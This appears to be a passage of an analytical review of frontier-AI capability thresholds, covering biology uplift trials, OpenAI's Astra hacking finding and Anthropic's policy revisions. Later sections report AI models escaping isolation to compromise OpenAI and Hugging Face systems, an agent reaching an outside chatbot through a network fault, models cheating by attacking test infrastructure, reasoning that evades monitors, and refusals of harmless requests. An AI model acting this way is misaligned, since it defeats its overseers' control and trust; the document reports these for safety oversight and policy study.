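| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
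| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The best evidence of uplift comes from the cell-growing task. The group with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). Among all participants, the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.059).

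These *p*-values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the models helped, so they are roughly half what the more common two-sided test would give. The team also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. Vaccaro and colleagues would tolerate this in a safety trial, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. The result is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it does not establish that the models helped.

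### Three accurate reports of the same result

A journalist could report that the models gave no help, since slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with them than without. Another could report modest help, based on an analysis Hong and colleagues ran after seeing how few people had finished. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. A third could report that the trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the intervals for both the main outcome and the pooled estimate extend to 2.62.

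All three reports are accurate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* combines the first two, reporting no significant advantage on the core tasks but "a positive trend". A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous level of uplift needs the third, which uses the upper end of the interval, 2.62. If that were the true ratio, about 17% of novices would succeed with the model, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety would be falsely reassuring. Presenting 1.42 as a measured effect would exaggerate the result, because the interval includes a ratio of 1, which means no effect.

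Because so few people succeeded, one or two different outcomes would also change the main ratio a lot. If two of the five people who succeeded in the internet group had failed, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.79.

To avoid this confusion, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any uplift above a limit set in advance. The stricter test that Raman and colleagues describe does the same. By that standard, Active Site's main result rules out a tripling of the success rate for these novices and models, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

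### How small an effect the trial could detect

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. With about 150 people, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder for novices than the team's experts and pilot tests had suggested, and the internet group succeeded only about a third as often as assumed.

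If the models had doubled novices' success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would probably have missed it. A trial of this size would have about a 40% chance of a significant result by a standard calculation, and just under 30% with the stricter exact test that the team used. Hong and colleagues report a similar chance, 36%, for a doubling of the odds, and 73% for a tripling.

Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. Detecting a fivefold uplift, which they give as an example of a worrying effect, would take about 45 per group. Active Site's trial was therefore too small to detect a doubling but large enough to detect a fivefold uplift. Whether it was large enough for a safety decision depends on how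 much uplift the developer considers dangerous, and a threshold that refers only to "meaningful" help doesn't specify an amount.

### Where the novices got stuck

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the steps, more people in the model group than in the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. A better analysis compared how far people progressed and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task. The extra progress might have led to more successes in a longer trial, but partial progress is not enough to make a virus.

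One explanation for the low success rates is that novices lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reading the model group's conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate in the lab could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

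The models had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% may be too high for the other participants, though, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Newer models still make many mistakes in this kind of work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of tasks that required developing a complete protocol for assembling DNA, and it left 14 of 50 unsolved even with ten attempts at each.

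*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers, since the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument, because more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

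### Larger effects on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift when novices worked entirely on computers. ("Dual-use" work can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means done by computer.) Participants spent up to 13 hours on a problem. On the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI also uses, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of eight sets of tasks.

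The study's abstract states that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the effect if read as a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them, and another 47 did the programming tasks. The abstract also states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the main text, these people gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because they may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

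Both groups of researchers used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models explain little of the gap between these results and Active Site's. One likely reason for the gap is that people can copy a correct answer from a screen but have to carry out a laboratory procedure themselves. Another is that an average score over many questions reflects small improvements, whereas Active Site's main outcome counted only people who succeeded at three difficult tasks. The models may also have helped mainly with finding information. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one set of tasks, novices with models did no better than those without, though missing instructions and some refusals make this result less reliable.

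Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 also had novices plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trial found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model stricter safeguards. They criticise earlier uplift trials for using samples as small as eight to ten people, and company trials for typically testing only one model at a time. A planning trial can show whether a model improves a plan, but not whether the same people could carry it out.

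*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which AI appeared to help more than it did in Active Site's trial. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, so the uplift ratio fell from 3 to 1.3. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the model contributed.

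Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should not aim for statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where and how a model helps. Such records can capture errors that a written benchmark would be unlikely to reveal. For example, an early version of their setup, with a model that accepted video and speech, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a developer can't rule out dangerous uplift by observing ten people.

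### What forecasters had expected

Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, researchers asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

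| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. All three groups expected the models to help, but their forecasts for the model group were above the 95% interval around its 5.2% success rate, which extends only to about 13%. The uplift ratio they expected fits the result much better. The overall forecasts imply a ratio of about 2.3, which is inside the trial's interval.

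The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision is reasonable because the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling.

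Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a new trial instead found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the forecasters would roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk. They had overestimated the first trial's results, and Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence of fixable mistakes suggests that some may now have overcorrected.

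### Trials are slower than releases

Four new frontier models appeared during Active Site's trial. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped to run it, points out that companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks before anyone analyses the results. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the full paper appeared in February 2026. If an eight-week trial of Astra had started on the day of the model's release, it would have finished at the end of October, shortly before SecureBio reported on the next model.

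Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, testing several models together and using the results to check whether the quicker benchmarks are still informative. He thinks money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for one leading biology benchmark, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year. He accepts that a company would sometimes release a model before the trial was complete. This is tolerable if the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is low, but not if anyone can download the model's weights, because the company can't take them back. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

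Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only as occasional checks or when the prediction is worrying. This could save a lot of time, but only if the relationship between scores and uplift is stable. The trials from 2025 suggest that it varies greatly with the task. The method also wouldn't work with saturated benchmarks.

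A trial measures a model and its users together, and Righetti warns that unskilled users can make a model look less capable than it is. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped them diagnose problems. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices who used models scored 25.3%.

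People who used the models more in Active Site's trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't show that more practice wouldn't have helped, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. A test for a threshold about novices should include some lack of skill at using models, since real novices lack it too. But a determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, and people in general are becoming more practised. The trial is therefore a better estimate of what typical novices could do in mid-2025 than of the most a novice could achieve.

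### Whether to study novices or experts

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will probably benefit from a model's new ability long before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed may act too late. The critics also point out that the best-known biological attackers had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific degrees, and the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was probably a senior government researcher.

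The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have doctorates in biology, and the same tiny share of each group would like to cause mass death. Would-be attackers without a doctorate would outnumber those with one by about 1,500 to 1. If all successful attacks were equally deadly, novices would be the greater danger if their chance of success exceeded one in 1,500, even if every expert succeeded. Below that level, the greater danger would depend on how much more likely experts were to succeed. Experts might also cause more deaths per attack, which would make them a greater danger than this comparison suggests.

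The number of novices is a good reason to treat novice uplift as very dangerous when it arrives, but it doesn't resolve the critics' point about timing. Trials with experts could give an earlier warning. Both kinds of trial are relevant to OpenAI's thresholds, because High concerns novices and Critical includes help to experts. People between these two groups may also matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect on the task of growing cells, but nearly all its participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about people with real training.

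Righetti agrees that researchers should begin testing ways to study experts now, though he expects such trials to be much harder. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. They also differ so much in skill that chance could easily put the best ones in the same group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with the model and another without it, in random order, and comparing that person's two results. The tasks would need to be equally difficult, and what experts learned from the first must not help them with the second.

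## Decisions made because danger could not be ruled out

When Active Site's trial began in June 2025, Anthropic had already put stronger safeguards on one of the models in it, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer show that the model was safe without them. A month later, OpenAI made the same kind of decision about biology, and in August 2026 it made another about hacking. The hacking case is the most informative of the three because OpenAI went from doubt to a definite finding in less than four weeks and published enough evidence for outsiders to question the finding.

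### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it activated ASL-3 for the first time, without having established that the model was over the threshold.

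Part of the evidence was the trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet, a large enough difference to cast doubt on a claim that the model was safe.

Anthropic responded by making the model's weights harder to steal and by adding classifiers that block a narrow range of questions about such weapons. It had started building these protections before it knew that Opus 4 would need them, so it didn't have to delay the release. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic said it might remove the new safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

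Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Active Site's trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate in the laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. Anthropic's decision was reasonable even if Opus 4 was harmless, because the company could bear the burden and the possible harm was enormous.

### OpenAI's precaution in biology

In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its testing, consulting outside experts and adding security controls. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI later cited its June work as a precedent for how it handled Astra.

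The wording has barely changed since. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". After fourteen months, this precaution is in effect a standing policy. It has lasted because each flagship model is usually at least as capable as the one before, so a company that couldn't rule out danger in the last model will rarely be able to do so in the next without a better test. OpenAI has said that further laboratory trials might change its mind, but it hasn't specified what result would be good enough, so even a large and reassuring trial could leave the safeguards in place.

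SecureBio's tests of Astra give some idea of how much this policy inconveniences users. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's own test found a smaller rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

About one in six of the requests Astra should have refused got through, according to the same figures. OpenAI is less worried about a single lapse in biology, because it expects that a novice would need tailored help at many steps and that refusals and bans would slow the novice down. That argument is weaker for hacking, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

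### Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI had prepared for the High level in cybersecurity well before February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a December 2025 brief for Bloomberg Government, that the company was already assuming new models could pose that level of risk.

The Critical level arrived with much less warning. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can turn unknown flaws into working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a high-level goal.

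On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this level out. It announced the conclusion the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring all the model's work with tools, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

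By 1 September, OpenAI had stopped hedging and judged that Astra met the threshold. Its best evidence came from two long tests, one on a widely used browser and one on the core of an operating system. Human experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had the software's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work.

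In the browser test, Astra broke in after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. With the adapted attack, opening a single file in the browser let an attacker run commands on the computer. In the operating system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. An attacker would have to get into the computer first to use this. OpenAI's announcement describes several flaws combined into one attack, while its safety report, published two days later, describes an attack that used one of them.

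If OpenAI had stopped after 29 hours, without the second browser attempt, it could have exaggerated the result by reporting a break-in to a hardened browser, or falsely reassured itself by dismissing the success because of the missing protections. In the follow-up, a person told Astra what to do next, but not how to do it. Whether that counts as human intervention depends on how strictly one reads the phrase, but an attacker could easily make the same request.

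### Whether OpenAI and Irregular can both be right

Irregular, which also tested Astra before its release, found a large improvement but no success against the best-defended targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
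| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several zero-days. One let an attacker with network access run commands on servers that use a popular database program. Another worked against a browser, but Irregular had switched off its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

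These findings don't contradict OpenAI's. The threshold refers to "hardened" systems, not "fully hardened" ones, and the official release of a major browser is hardened in any ordinary sense. The test conditions also differed, since OpenAI let Astra use the web while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Irregular's report gives neither the time nor the number of subagents it allowed, so Astra's failures in those tests may partly reflect a smaller effort.

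Irregular's finding of zero successes is also less informative than it looks. Irregular doesn't report how many of the 226 challenges involved fully hardened targets. Only seven challenges were rated Elite, and failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

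The word "many" is also a weak point in OpenAI's own case, because nothing published shows Astra defeating many hardened critical systems, at every level of severity, without help. OpenAI names two kinds of hardened target that Astra broke into completely. Astra also used two zero-days during the refreshed version of ExploitBench and defeated 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, an internal test in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. But Sandbox Bench tests individual components, which OpenAI's own systems surround with further layers of protection.

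OpenAI's summary of the finding is looser than the threshold. It describes a model that "with the right tools and access" can exploit new flaws across many "well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step, but it doesn't call those systems "critical" or mention severity levels. The summary follows the first of the two conditions. OpenAI doesn't say whether it thinks Astra also met the second, which doesn't require "many" targets.

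There is still a good argument for the finding. Browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software, so a model that can break into both can probably break into many less protected systems. OpenAI may also have evidence it can't publish until the flaws are fixed. The published evidence fully supports "cannot rule out", while "meets" also requires a plausible extrapolation. The difference had little effect on the safeguards, because OpenAI had already acted on the weaker finding. It matters more to outsiders who use the determination to judge how close other models are to the same level.

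### What OpenAI released on 3 September

Before it could release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against two dangers, people who misuse the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it out of its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of such attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to get around the full set of protections and found no way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own search found new ways to get help with exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them.

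OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restrictions affect honest users because security workers often write a harmless exploit to check whether a flaw is real and how urgent the repair is. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities.

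The evidence on Astra's own conduct is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But part of the protection against unauthorised actions depends on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, and Astra can control that reasoning better than its predecessor, Sol. In tests by AISI, Astra followed an instruction constraining its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, that monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them, which is a strong reason to monitor actions as well as reasoning.

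### What the threshold caused and what the Hugging Face break-in caused

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal hacking evaluation, a month before the Astra announcement, in which other OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

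日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Astra was not involved and that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model used an internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and to reach the internet.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI later used to assess Astra. It was meant to be a safe proxy task, but it led to a real break-in. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but evaluators have to remove some of those safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability.

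OpenAI's statements can be used to roughly separate what it did that summer because of the threshold from what it did for other reasons, even though the two events came so close together that it's easy to credit the threshold with all of it.

| Response | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Pausing frontier models on research computers if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | Break-in |
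| Pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Break-in |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Break-in |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Threshold |
| Monitoring all other Astra work with tools | Threshold |
| Encrypting Astra's weights and limiting access to its hacking abilities | Threshold |
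| Holding back the largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |

The effects of the accident and the threshold can't be fully separated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply as a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI gave both the accident and the threshold as reasons for slowing down. But the general pause in training followed the accident, while the threshold mostly led to restrictions on Astra. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a red line alone would make a company stop training.

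### Duties that start after the training they should cover

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But a developer can test only what it has already trained, so by the time it learns that a model needs these safeguards, some of the development they should have covered is already over. Nobody knows how long Astra had its abilities before the August tests. Until those tests, OpenAI had to rely on rules for a less capable model and on whatever controls it had added since the break-in.

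*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size, as High. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but if the escaped model was no more capable than Sol, a model below the Critical threshold did the kind of thing that safeguards during development are meant to prevent. In that case, the threshold was too high for this danger, and testing Astra earlier would not have helped.

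Developers have several ways to reduce the delay. They can test partly trained versions of a model, although an ability may still appear between two tests. They can forecast the next model's abilities from earlier ones and apply the stricter rules in advance. Or they can protect all frontier training, whatever the tests show. OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at or above Sol's level is close to this last approach. The company estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is a lot of computing power to use on models that may turn out to be harmless, but the protection no longer depends on a test coming at the right moment.

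OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were ready and the pause could end. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that companies need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Axios cautioned that nothing guarantees companies will take that time, and noted that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI.

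### The promised rewrite of the framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training and deployment. Journalists described this as a rewrite. Over the next three months, OpenAI published a series of separate documents. On 28 September, it published early guidelines for safety cases in training and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at three stages but is not a new edition of the Preparedness Framework.

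According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at the research stage because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm on its own. Frontier training runs without an internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so the company can find weaknesses. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour, as well as on classifiers and monitoring. At public release, OpenAI adds outside testing for the most capable models and investigates suspicious users. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

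In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. On September 20, an agent OpenAI was training exploited a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was highest-priority, that was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

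OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since set up a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control removes a technical delay but doesn't make people give the order any sooner.

Under the November approach, containment during research applies to frontier models in general, so it no longer has to wait for a finding that a model is Critical. This is an improvement on what happened in August. But it is harder for outsiders to check whether a model deserved to pass an internal safety review than to compare published test results with a published threshold, as they can for Astra. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, but gives no measurable standard.

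Outside assessors may make up for some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the November statement, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI has also proposed that developers adopt a shared series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra had become weaker. The proposal does not specify the level of that threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

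## A threshold that was redefined and then met: automated AI research at Anthropic

OpenAI could point to the software that Astra had broken into. It is harder to tell when Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been met, because the threshold mainly concerns how fast the whole company is improving its models. Anthropic reworded it in February 2026 and again later in the year. On 10 November, the company declared that it had met the threshold, one day after reporting that its newest model had not met it.

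### Version 3.0 and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. It explained that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic's example was biology, where quick tests could no longer settle whether the risk was low or high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that it supported didn't resolve the question, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. A developer could stay in this zone for years if each new model arrives before there is good evidence about the last one.

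Uncertainty about whether a model is over a threshold is a poor reason on its own to weaken a policy. A developer can still weigh the burden of safeguards against the harm they might prevent, as Anthropic in effect did when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The bigger problem was that Anthropic's higher safety levels called for protections that it thought one company might be unable to build. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by this stage, but found that they had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.

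Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises a public Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report every three to six months. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Each Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones that add significant risk, and explains why the company is going ahead.

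### The dispute over the dropped pause

The most controversial change was that Anthropic stopped implying it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Karnofsky, who proposed the tripwire criteria described earlier, led the work on version 3.0 and called this its biggest change. According to Williams and Freund's summary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, he and Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. They argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on leading models.

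The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The new arrangements also rely heavily on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. But Williams and Freund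 would rather have an honest statement of what the company will do than a promise it would probably not keep. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer was publishing in a structured way.

Their conclusion depends on how informative the reports are, and METR (2026) found problems with the first. In May, it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by this route, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

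Under version 3.0, outsiders can examine a written argument and find errors such as a miscounted survey response, which a pause commitment didn't allow. But publishing an argument doesn't oblige the company to stop when the argument fails. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for every release above a certain capability level.

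### From automating a researcher to doubling the pace

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, leave less time to build safeguards, and make the research hard for people to follow. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for this danger. A model would reach the lower one if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior remote researcher at the company. The higher one was "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

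Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with one, a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had previously used this as its working definition of the higher threshold, so the revision removed the lower one, along with a promise to produce an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists another update to the threshold since the previous report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the current policy, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, meaning "as much progress in one year" as it would otherwise see in two. It must be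 plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and Anthropic must think it likely that the trend, if it continued, would lead to even greater acceleration.

The reworded threshold is easier to meet in some ways, since Anthropic no longer has to attribute the doubling to one model and can act on a forecast. But it excludes a doubling caused mainly by hiring more people or buying more chips, as well as a single jump that seems unlikely to lead to more. The policy also no longer requires Anthropic to say whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job.

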